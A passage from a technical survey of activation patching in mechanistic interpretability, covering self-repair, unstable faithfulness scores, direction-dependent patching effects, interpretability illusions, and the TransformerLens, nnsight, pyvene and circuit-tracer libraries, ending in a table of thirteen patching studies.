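Some of the repair occurred where no later head or MLP layer existed to provide it. The cause was the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the scale falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains is amplified:

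$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Even a small change in scale can matter. In a hypothetical case where the logit is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and $\Delta DE$ is −0.5, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where the head matters most. They treat the figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect.

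Individual MLP neurons account for some of the remaining repair. They normally cancel part of a head's output, and cancel less when the head is ablated. Which neurons do this varies with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher can't simply ablate a fixed set of neurons along with the head to prevent the repair.

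Rushing and Nanda thought circuit searches could still work despite self-repair, because a search only has to decide whether a component matters. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out when self-repair reduces their measured effect. A search is more likely to miss borderline components. The argument also depends on the repair being partial, but on a narrow task it can be almost complete, as it was when Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers.

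TransformerLens makes it very easy to run a misleading experiment, because a hook that zeroes a head takes one line of code, and zero ablation disturbs the LayerNorm scale more than the alternatives do. The result is also easy to check, because the cached clean run contains what a researcher needs to calculate the head's direct effect and compare it with the ablation. The LayerNorm scale has its own hook point, so the researcher can hold it at its clean value, as Rushing and Nanda suggest.

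*reward-lens* returns attribution and patching results in the same format so that users can plot them together. On two reward models, which score a response with a single number, the average rank correlations between the two sets of results were −0.256 and −0.027. The attributions alone therefore gave almost no information about which components had large patching effects.

### One circuit with several faithfulness scores

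Tests of a whole circuit ablate everything outside it at once, so the result also depends on what replaces the missing activations. The often-quoted 87% faithfulness score for the IOI circuit comes from replacing the other heads' outputs with averages over reference prompts. Researchers can also use zeros or values from another prompt, and can remove whole components or single connections. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested published circuits under other reasonable choices like these and found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to them. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

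One reason is that the type of ablation partly determines the task being tested. Replacing activations with their averages over the reference prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, which later components can use. Zero ablation removes this information, making the task harder for the same heads.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of each head in GPT-2 small with its value on a single reference prompt with three unrelated names, instead of an average over many prompts. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit this way lowered the logit difference by 1.44, about three times the gap of 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported. If the full model's logit difference is about 3.56, the circuit keeps roughly 60% of it instead of 87%. The two tests may differ in other details, such as the token positions they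 ablate, so the kind of replacement may not explain the whole change.

In the same experiment, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. A single number therefore can't describe what the rest of the model contributes.

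The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues provides a common procedure that makes scores comparable, but this doesn't show that the chosen ablation is right for every claim. A faithfulness score is better read as describing a circuit under a particular ablation. With hooks, changing the replacement value takes a line or two of code, so two researchers can easily publish scores that look comparable but aren't. Either of them could also report the score under several ablations with little extra work. Miller and colleagues released a library that implements many of the options.

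### Interactions between a component and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the result of every patching experiment depends on the rest of the model in this way, even when a researcher patches only one component. They return to causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues used in 2020, and work out what each direction of patching estimates.

Let $Y_{rc}$ be the logit difference, where $r$ shows which prompt the model runs on and $c$ shows which prompt the component's activation comes from. A 1 means clean and a 0 means corrupted. $Y_{11}$ and $Y_{00}$ are then the ordinary clean and corrupted runs. $Y_{01}$ is the denoising run, with a clean activation in a corrupted run, and $Y_{10}$ is the noising run. The effects are

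$$PIE = Y_{01} - Y_{00} \qquad NIE = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$$

The first is the pure indirect effect, measured by denoising. The second is the natural indirect effect, measured by noising. Their difference is the interaction:

$$INT = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

so that $NIE = PIE + INT$.

A hypothetical model with two components, M and B, shows what the interaction means. Let $m$ be 1 when M is clean and 0 when it is corrupted, and define $b$ the same way for B. If the researcher patches M, the rest of the model is just B.

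| Logit difference | $Y_{00}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{11}$ | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m + 2b$ (independent) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $4mb$ (each needs the other) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $4\max(m, b)$ (either is enough) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The last two rows are the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain why the direction of patching matters. The interaction expresses this distinction as a number, which can also take intermediate values. It is positive when the rest of the clean run makes M more important and negative when the rest of the run makes M less important.

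Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated these values for every head in GPT-2 small over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Five of the heads show how far the two directions can disagree:

| Head | Role in the circuit | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
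| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Denoising ranks head 9.9 first among the 144 heads, but noising ranks it twelfth and even makes head 9.6 look harmful, although 9.6 copies the right name. Denoising, in turn, almost misses head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name and the later heads therefore have nothing to use. Each method is poor at finding a different part of the circuit, so neither ranking is simply better.

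The disagreement depends heavily on the prompts. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.509 with these prompts but 0.919 when the corrupted prompt merely swapped the names. In GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names, it fell to 0.15. A bound in the paper explains the pattern:

$$|INT| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component at that point, and $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the curvature of the rest of the network. The interaction is small when the prompts are very similar, because both changes are small, and it is zero when the later layers respond linearly. Vig and colleagues assumed that interactions were negligible, which was reasonable for prompts that differed by one pronoun.

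Using very similar prompts doesn't solve the problem. With the swapped names, a noising search would leave all four induction heads out of its top 26. Compiled test models, which researchers build from a known program to evaluate circuit-finding methods, are also a poor way to check whether a method can handle interactions, because interactions were practically zero everywhere in 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined.

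Components interact with each other as well. If $Y(A)$ is the logit difference after ablating A, then

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(A, B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that nothing is ablated and $xINT$ is the cross-interaction. GPT-2's greater-than task provides a real case. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, which would suggest a joint loss of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the cross-interaction was 0.216. The layers partly cover for each other, and testing them separately understates their joint importance. Larger sets add a term for every triple, every group of four and so on, so nobody can calculate all of them for a circuit of ordinary size.

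The sign of a head's interaction is a useful clue but doesn't identify a backup. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative interactions, which suggests that they should become more important once the name movers are removed. But three of them had almost the same effect after the removal as before, while the effect of head 10.2, whose interaction was only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Finding out which heads replace which others still requires ablating groups of them.

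A standard sweep patches in one direction and gives one number per head, which is easy to mistake for a fixed property of the head. Patching in both directions is enough to reveal the interaction. In GPT-2 small, this takes 288 patched passes instead of 144, or about 14 seconds at 0.05 seconds per pass. The library's speed makes the second sweep easy to run, but the researcher has to think of running it.

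### Finding a fact and editing it

Other errors come from treating a patching result as evidence about a different operation. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that middle MLP layers recall facts, and then changed individual facts the model recalled by editing the weights of one such layer. The edits' success seemed to support the tracing results.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. If so, facts with a large tracing effect at a given layer should be easier to edit there. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13. Success depended heavily on the choice of layer, but some layers were better to edit than others regardless of the tracing result for the particular fact. Even in versions of the editing problem designed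 to resemble tracing more closely, the tracing effect explained at most a few per cent of the variation in success beyond that explained by layer choice.

An edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model recalls it, so a successful edit elsewhere doesn't prove that tracing found the wrong place. Suppose a middle layer adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle". If an edit leaves that layer alone and makes another layer add 10 to the logit of "Paris", the model would give the new answer. Tracing tests which states carry the information that restores the original answer, while editing changes weights to produce a new one, so success at one shouldn't be used as evidence about the other.

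TransformerLens makes researchers slightly more likely to draw unsupported conclusions about editing from patching results, because it is much better suited to patching than to testing edits. Patching each layer in turn takes a few lines of code, but hooks change activations only while the model runs. Testing an edit requires changing the weights, then checking that the new fact survives rephrasing and that unrelated facts remain intact. The library doesn't make those checks noticeably easier.

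### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, offered a possible explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation. In the simplest case, the part is the activation's component along one direction. If $h$ is the activation in the current run, $h_s$ is the one from the source run and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

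$$h' = h + \left(v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h\right) v$$

When researchers patch along a direction $v$, they usually want to learn where a model represents a variable, such as which name comes first. They often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that gives the expected answers when patched.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an activation is $(x, y)$. The value of $x$ is 1 or −1 depending on the variable, but later layers don't use it, so it is disconnected from the output. The second coordinate, $y$, is dormant, meaning that it could change the answer but is always 0 on real prompts. This activation therefore plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

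Now take $h = (-1, 0)$ and $h_s = (1, 0)$, and patch along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The dot products are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so

$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The dormant coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, which changes the answer. Reversing the two prompts gives $(0, -1)$ and the opposite answer, so the direction seems to control the variable perfectly. But patching the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$ and has no effect, because the dormant coordinate is 0 in both prompts. Patching along the direction changes the answer only because it transfers information from the first coordinate to the second, which influences the answer.

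Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Patching a direction found by DAS had a substantial effect, although patching the whole layer did very little. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. They also showed that patching a direction is closely related to the kind of weight edit Meng and colleagues used, so an edit could succeed through a dormant pathway in a layer that normally has little to do with the fact being edited.

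Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would consider good. They attributed the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is more about which cases should be called illusions and how often real ones occur than about the geometry.

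Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching them off showed which patches depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", DAS often found the planted pathway. For the three more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathway. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was strong, the share was at most 7%. Training a direction only to make patches succeed can therefore favour a false mechanism that is easier to exploit than the real one.

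That experiment doesn't show how often such pathways exist naturally, and other results from the same study fit the reply by Wu and colleagues better. In an unmodified Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, Liu and Chen barred DAS from using its original direction and the direction of greatest variation. It still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes relied heavily on later neurons being outside their usual range. The genuine information probably spans several directions, so finding it again after removing one or two isn't necessarily an illusion.

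Ordinary patching of whole heads doesn't have this problem in the same form, because a coordinate that is always zero remains zero in the patched activation. The error becomes possible when a researcher uses a hook to patch a trained direction. Patching the whole activation as well takes one more run and would reveal the error in the example above. This check isn't always decisive, since an activation may contain two real signals that cancel when both are patched, but a large difference between the two results is a good reason to look further.

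### States the model never reaches

Dormant pathways are an extreme case of a more general problem. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) asked whether patched activations look like anything the model produces by itself. Its simplest proof uses a circle of radius 1 that contains all the natural activations of some class. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on the circle, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle because it is $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

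The proof concerns patches that combine parts of two activations. Copying a head's whole output avoids such a combination at the head, since the model produced that vector. But the residual stream then contains one prompt's head output added to the other components' outputs from another prompt, and the later layers may never receive such a sum in an unpatched run.

Grant and colleagues found measurable divergence with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. They did not conclude that these methods are invalid, because a change that has no effect on later layers does not undermine most claims. The divergence is harmful when the unnatural state activates something that is normally inactive.

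They constructed a small network to show this. One of its neurons computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The inputs for class A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and those for class B are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The neuron outputs zero for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B input becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The neuron now outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer A. For the second B input, the same addition works through a different neuron that A inputs normally use. The patch succeeds both times, but only the second success reveals anything about how the network recognises A.

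As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a separate synthetic task, DAS trained only to produce the expected answers left a distance of 0.032 between patched and natural activations, while DAS trained only on a modified version of the penalty left 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. Grant and colleagues acknowledged that a smaller distance only reduces the risk and that they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

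Distance from natural activations is a poor indicator that a successful patch worked by the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen used their planted pathways to test whether various measures could detect such patches. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. This may be because a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism needs a larger change.

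This casts doubt on a check in the *reward-lens* library, which can flag patched activations that lie far from natural ones. The check uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. It labels a distant patch as harmful if its effect is large and harmless if its effect is small. Liu and Chen did not test the library, but Mahalanobis distance alone scored from 0.28 to 0.82 in their experiments.

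Their own test records the activation range of each MLP neuron after the patch on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the patched run with every neuron held within its range and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. If much of it does, the patch probably relied on abnormal activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Versions that also compared combinations of neurons did better in most of these cases, but none worked reliably everywhere.

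In the four unmodified models, Liu and Chen flagged none of the successful patches of a whole residual-stream vector. The share flagged was at most 0.8% for all the standard interventions they tried, including ordinary DAS. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the false successes that involved abnormal neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only abnormal combinations. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against false successes that involve abnormal neurons, but almost no evidence about those that involve only abnormal combinations.

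The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When DAS had to avoid the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model and self-repair could distort their test too.

TransformerLens accepts any replacement tensor of the right shape, whether or not the model could produce it, so an ordinary patching run gives no warning of an unnatural state. Hooks also make it easy to clamp later neurons, and Liu and Chen used the library to run all four language models in their study. But their check needs a set of natural prompts, a recorded range for every later neuron and another pass for each patch. It takes considerably more work than running a sweep in both directions, and it still misses the unnatural combinations.

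## Newer models, other libraries and TransformerLens 3.0, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can only use TransformerLens on models that the library can load. Before version 3.0, someone first had to rewrite each architecture for `HookedTransformer`.

Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, became the library's primary maintainer in April 2024 and talked to about a dozen users. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he wrote that missing models were among their most common complaints and that many people didn't know how to add one. His successor, Larson (2026), agreed in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calling new models the biggest pain point of the first two versions because support lagged behind the field and requests for particular models kept accumulating.

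### Rewritten models and the case for graphpatch

A rewritten model can also differ slightly from the original. A wrong constant or a different order of rounding changes the activations without causing an error. Meyer listed matching Hugging Face's logits as one of the two main problems with new models, and planned to require contributors to submit a table of logits as evidence. Version 2.2.0, released in July 2024, "greatly improves model accuracy across the board", according to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog, so earlier versions were presumably somewhat inaccurate for several models. Such errors are unlikely to hide a head with a large patching effect, but they could matter for small effects or for comparisons between libraries.

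The developer of graphpatch, another Python library for activation patching, objected to the design itself after trying to replicate Meng and colleagues' fact-editing method on Llama, a family of models from Meta. The method needs the result of a multiplication inside the MLP, but no module outputs that value. An ordinary PyTorch hook can read it only because the next step is a module that takes it as input. To replace the value, a researcher would have to patch the input of every step that uses it, and each of those steps would also have to be a module.

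TransformerLens provides hook points only for models that someone has already converted. graphpatch's developer considered this the wrong approach because it is hard to maintain and requires advance work for every model. graphpatch instead automatically compiles a graph of the original model's operations, and users patch values by their names in that graph. In one example, setting the logit for "Paris" to zero makes Llama continue "The Eiffel Tower, located in" with "the heart of the French capital".

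Other tools faced the same trade-off. *auto matching hidden layers in pytorch llms* describes writing a wrapper for every model as "a never-ending battle", but asking users to name the layers themselves passes the complexity to them. It proposes detecting the layers automatically, which works because most language models have the same basic structure.

### The same patch in nnsight

nnsight and pyvene both leave the Hugging Face model as it is and attach interventions to its modules. With nnsight, the researcher writes ordinary-looking code inside a `trace` block, and the library carries it out during the forward pass. The code below patches the value vectors of head 9.9, as the earlier example with PyTorch hooks did:

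```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2")
cols = slice(2112, 2176)

with model.trace(clean):
    saved = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_attn.output[:, :, cols].save()

with model.trace(corrupted):
    model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_attn.output[:, :, cols] = saved
    logits = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

The researcher no longer has to write a hook function or remember to remove it. But the module names and column numbers still come from Hugging Face's GPT-2, so the script is still just as easy to get wrong and just as hard to reuse on another model. The results may not match TransformerLens exactly, because TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-text marker by default and GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't.

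nnterp, a newer package, addresses the naming problem by putting a TransformerLens-style interface on top of nnsight, according to the online guide *Mechanistic Interpretability*. The guide also notes that nnsight can run models of any size through NDIF, a remote cluster. A researcher writes the experiment locally and the cluster runs the model, much as Garcon did inside Anthropic.

pyvene, released in 2024, comes from the researchers who developed interchange interventions. The user describes an intervention in a configuration that gives the layer, the component and the type of replacement, then supplies a base prompt and a source prompt. pyvene attaches the hooks, using a table that translates its component names into the modules of each supported architecture. The replacement can include trainable parameters, so the library suits methods such as DAS, which learn the direction to patch.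 It is less convenient for improvising, since a hook function can contain any code at all.

### TransformerBridge

Meyer's 2.0 announcement listed three possible ways to support more models: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plugins that people could publish separately, and shared configuration for the existing code. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer, but the wrapper idea eventually became TransformerBridge.

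Meyer asked for $10,000 on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, to cover two months of his own time on the work, and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. Nanda, who had suggested applying, paid for the two months and wrote that he had often heard complaints about the problem. He also disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. During the beta, Meyer reported that the new version covered about 90% of use cases and had "hypothetical support" for almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 in version 2.

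Jonah Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 on 17 April. TransformerBridge loads the Hugging Face model and keeps the model's code. An architecture adapter maps the model's modules to a standard set of components, such as blocks, attention and MLPs, each with standard hook points. For GPT-2, the adapter also splits the combined output of `c_attn` into queries, keys and values. The value patch therefore goes to `blocks.9.attn.v.hook_out` at head index 9, and the user doesn't have to calculate column numbers.

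At launch, the bridge supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen model families. Supported models have not necessarily been tested. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* gives each model a status, and the maintainers are still checking more models.

The library's README also describes its support for Mamba as experimental. Mamba is a family of models that replace attention with a different way of carrying information forward. TransformerLens has tests for its Mamba adapters, but its main verification suite doesn't cover them because it assumes a model has the parts of a transformer.

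Several more releases followed. By August 2026, installing NeuronScope, a command-line tool built on the library, also installed TransformerLens 3.6.0. GitCode's *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a mirror of the code repository stored in September, includes work on loading models across several GPUs, which the bridge could not do at launch. It also includes many new adapters, several of which list Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a co-author. Larson had announced that he was building a Claude tool to draft adapters. Some of the largest new models are listed but not yet verified, and the developers tested the adapters for these on tiny models with the same structure.

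The bridge still carries some of the risk of rewriting a model, because exposing a value inside attention can mean recomputing part of the attention calculation. One commit in the mirror fixes recomputed attention code that handled position information incorrectly for some models. A component test showed an error of about 0.005, even though the complete model's output matched Hugging Face's exactly. Comparing final logits can therefore miss a mistake in the code researchers use to study attention.

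### Rerunning an older notebook

A notebook that calls `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` should still run on version 3, which keeps the old class alongside the new one. Larson removed only two features, the `move_model` argument and the `cache_all` function. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, `HookedTransformer` is deprecated and will be removed in the next major version.

Notebooks from 2022 or 2023 may also break because, before version 2.0, the maintainers sometimes renamed things without changing the major version number. Meyer found a handful of such breaks while updating old demos. Anyone who wants the original numbers is best off installing the library version the notebook was written for.

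Moving the notebook to the bridge takes a new import and a new loading call, but the numbers may change. The old loader folded and centred the weights, while the bridge keeps Hugging Face's weights as they are. One more line restores the old processing:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
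```

The migration guide from TransformerLens names direct logit attribution as an analysis that may need this line. The earlier example of a model with a stream of width 4 shows why. It had $d = (2, 1, -1, 0)$, a standard deviation of 2 and every LayerNorm scale $\gamma$ equal to 1. Suppose instead that $\gamma = (1, 3, 1, 1)$. With folded weights, the final matrix already includes $\gamma$, so old code only multiplies each term by the matrix direction and divides by $\sigma$. With raw weights, the same code leaves $\gamma$ out:

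| Term | Correct contribution | Old formula on raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| MLP | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The old formula makes the token embedding look more important than the MLP, when the reverse is true. The code runs without errors, and a bar chart of the contributions would look reasonable. Researchers can catch the mistake by adding up the contributions, including any constant bias, and comparing the total with the model's actual logit difference.

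Ordinary activation patching is much safer because folding and centring don't change what the model computes, and the run that saves the activation uses the same weights as the run that receives it. Patching a whole head or the whole residual stream should therefore give the same logit difference with or without folding and centring, apart from rounding.

Zero ablation can change, however. If $A_j$ is a head's attention weight on position $j$, $x_j$ is the input there and $b_V$ is the bias of the values, the head writes

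$$W_O \sum_j A_j (W_V x_j + b_V) = W_O \sum_j A_j W_V x_j + W_O b_V$$

because the attention weights sum to one. The old loader moves the constant $W_O b_V$ into the layer's output bias, so zeroing the head's values leaves it in place. On raw weights, the same hook removes the constant as well. The loss that Nanda's demo reports after zeroing head 0.8 may therefore come out differently on the bridge. Mean ablation avoids the problem, since the average includes the constant.

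A single token's logit can also shift, because the old loader centred the final matrix across the vocabulary. Centring changes every logit at a position by the same amount, so it doesn't affect probabilities or logit differences.

The standard hook names have changed too. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, though the old name still works as an alias. Larson expects the aliases to last through version 3 but may remove them in version 4.

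Some TransformerBridge aliases need checking before use. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid` as old names for `attn.hook_out`. In the original library, `hook_attn_out` is what attention adds to the residual stream, and `hook_resid_mid` is the stream after that addition. The document also lists `hook_scale` and `hook_normalized` as names for one output, though `hook_scale` used to hold LayerNorm's divisor and `hook_normalized` held the normalised vector. These errors may be only in the documentation. A researcher can test the first pair by checking whether `hook_resid_pre` plus `hook_attn_out` equals `hook_resid_mid`.

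### From heads to learned features

While the maintainers were adding models, many researchers changed what they intervened on. A head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so finding that it matters may not explain much. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to split an activation $h$ into a larger set of features, each with a clearer meaning:

$$z = f(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}) \qquad \tilde{h} = W_{dec} z + b_{dec}$$

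The function $f$ prevents negative values, and training makes $\tilde{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. The number of features is often at least 32 times the width of the activation, and a factor of 32 would give 24,576 features at one place in GPT-2 small.

TransformerLens briefly included a class, `HookedSAETransformer`, that inserted SAEs into a `HookedTransformer`. Contributors added it in Meyer's first month as maintainer, and he removed it just before version 2.0. He directed its users to SAELens, a separate library by Joseph Bloom, who had asked Meyer to become maintainer. SAELens then handled training and analysing features, while TransformerLens still ran the model and changed its activations. The weights must still match across the two libraries, because an SAE trained on centred activations would receive slightly different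 inputs under the bridge's default settings.

Researchers can test a feature the same way they test a head, by setting it to zero and measuring the change in output. This takes one forward pass per active feature, which requires a lot of compute even in a small model. Attribution patching is faster but approximate.

Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid some of this approximation by using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. For a given prompt, the method freezes the attention patterns and the LayerNorm scales at the values the model computed. The input to a feature $t$, before its activation function, is then a weighted sum of what came earlier:

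$$p_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s w_{st}$$

The edge from $s$ to $t$ has the value $a_s w_{st}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{st}$ is the strength of its direct connection to $t$ on that prompt. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. One backward pass from $t$ gives all of its incoming edges. Direct logit attribution makes the same simplification of fixing the LayerNorm scale.

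Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *circuit-tracer* that freezing attention also limits the graph, which can show that information came from a token but often can't show why a head attended to that token. This is a large omission for IOI, because most of the circuit serves to direct the name movers' attention. Some newer tools try to fill this gap. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, announced graphs in 2026 that also trace attention.

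Transcoders also reconstruct the MLP outputs imperfectly, so the graph includes error nodes for the difference. If much of the influence on the answer passes through these nodes, the graph explains little of how the model produced it.

### Open circuit tracing and its check

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the method's public release on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna, who had studied the greater-than circuit, and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library, circuit-tracer, as Anthropic Fellows. It works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source feature-circuit work.

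The library is built on TransformerLens. Its main class, `ReplacementModel`, combines a language model with its transcoders and by default inherits from `HookedTransformer`, so all existing hooks and patching code work on it. nnsight is a second backend for models TransformerLens can't load. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a fork of the library, describes the nnsight version as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient, but Google's Gemma-3 models require it. Researchers were therefore still choosing between the convenience of TransformerLens and the wider range of models nnsight supports.

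With the new method, a researcher can make a graph from a single prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", without constructing a matched prompt or choosing a wrong answer, as the earlier tutorials required. By default, the graph covers up to ten likely next tokens, though the library can also trace a logit difference. People who don't write code can make graphs on Neuronpedia's website.

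Researchers still test a proposed explanation causally by intervening on the features grouped into it. They change some of these features and check whether the output changes as expected. In Hanna and colleagues' example, `(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)` sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3, and the model then returns new logits and feature activations. If the replacement value comes from another prompt, this is activation patching on a feature. If the researcher chooses a number instead, it is closer to ablation or steering, and the feature may never reach that number in normal text. The library can record a feature's activations on other prompts, which makes it easy to choose a realistic value.

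The check has also become easier to run. By August 2025, Neuronpedia's graph interface let users change features directly (Lin, 2025, *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*). But the default version of circuit-tracer will need further work if the TransformerLens maintainers remove `HookedTransformer` in version 4 as planned.

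## How far the library influenced what researchers studied

TransformerLens may have led more people to run patching experiments, and it may also have changed which models, components and tasks they studied. These are separate claims, since a tool that is easy to use can spread a method without changing what people study.

The best evidence that the library affected what researchers studied would be their own statements that they picked a model or task because the library supported it. Comparing users with non-users would also help, if both groups worked at the same time with similar hardware and mentors. The library was in public use by 1 November 2022, Wang and colleagues published their IOI study that month, and Nanda's problem list began to appear at the end of December. Any of the three could have drawn people towards small models and attention heads in 2023, so the dates alone can't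 show whether the library did.

### Thirteen papers and their software

The table compares thirteen patching studies. One of the newest, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent to explain the components of six published circuits.

| Study | Year | Model | Task | What they patched | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | 2020 | GPT-2, several sizes | Gender bias in pronouns | Neurons, heads | Hugging Face Transformers, own code |
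| Geiger, Richardson and Potts | 2020 | BERT | Entailment between words | Vectors at one location | Predates TransformerLens |
| Geiger, Lu and colleagues | 2021 | BERT | Entailment between sentences | Vectors at one location | Predates TransformerLens |
| Meng and colleagues | 2022 | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Factual recall | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs | Own code |
| Wang and colleagues | 2022 | GPT-2 small | IOI | Heads | EasyTransformer |
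| Heimersheim and Janiak | 2023 | Four-layer attention-only model | Docstrings | Heads | TransformerLens |
| Conmy and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-2 small and smaller models | IOI, greater-than, docstrings | Connections between heads and MLP layers | TransformerLens |
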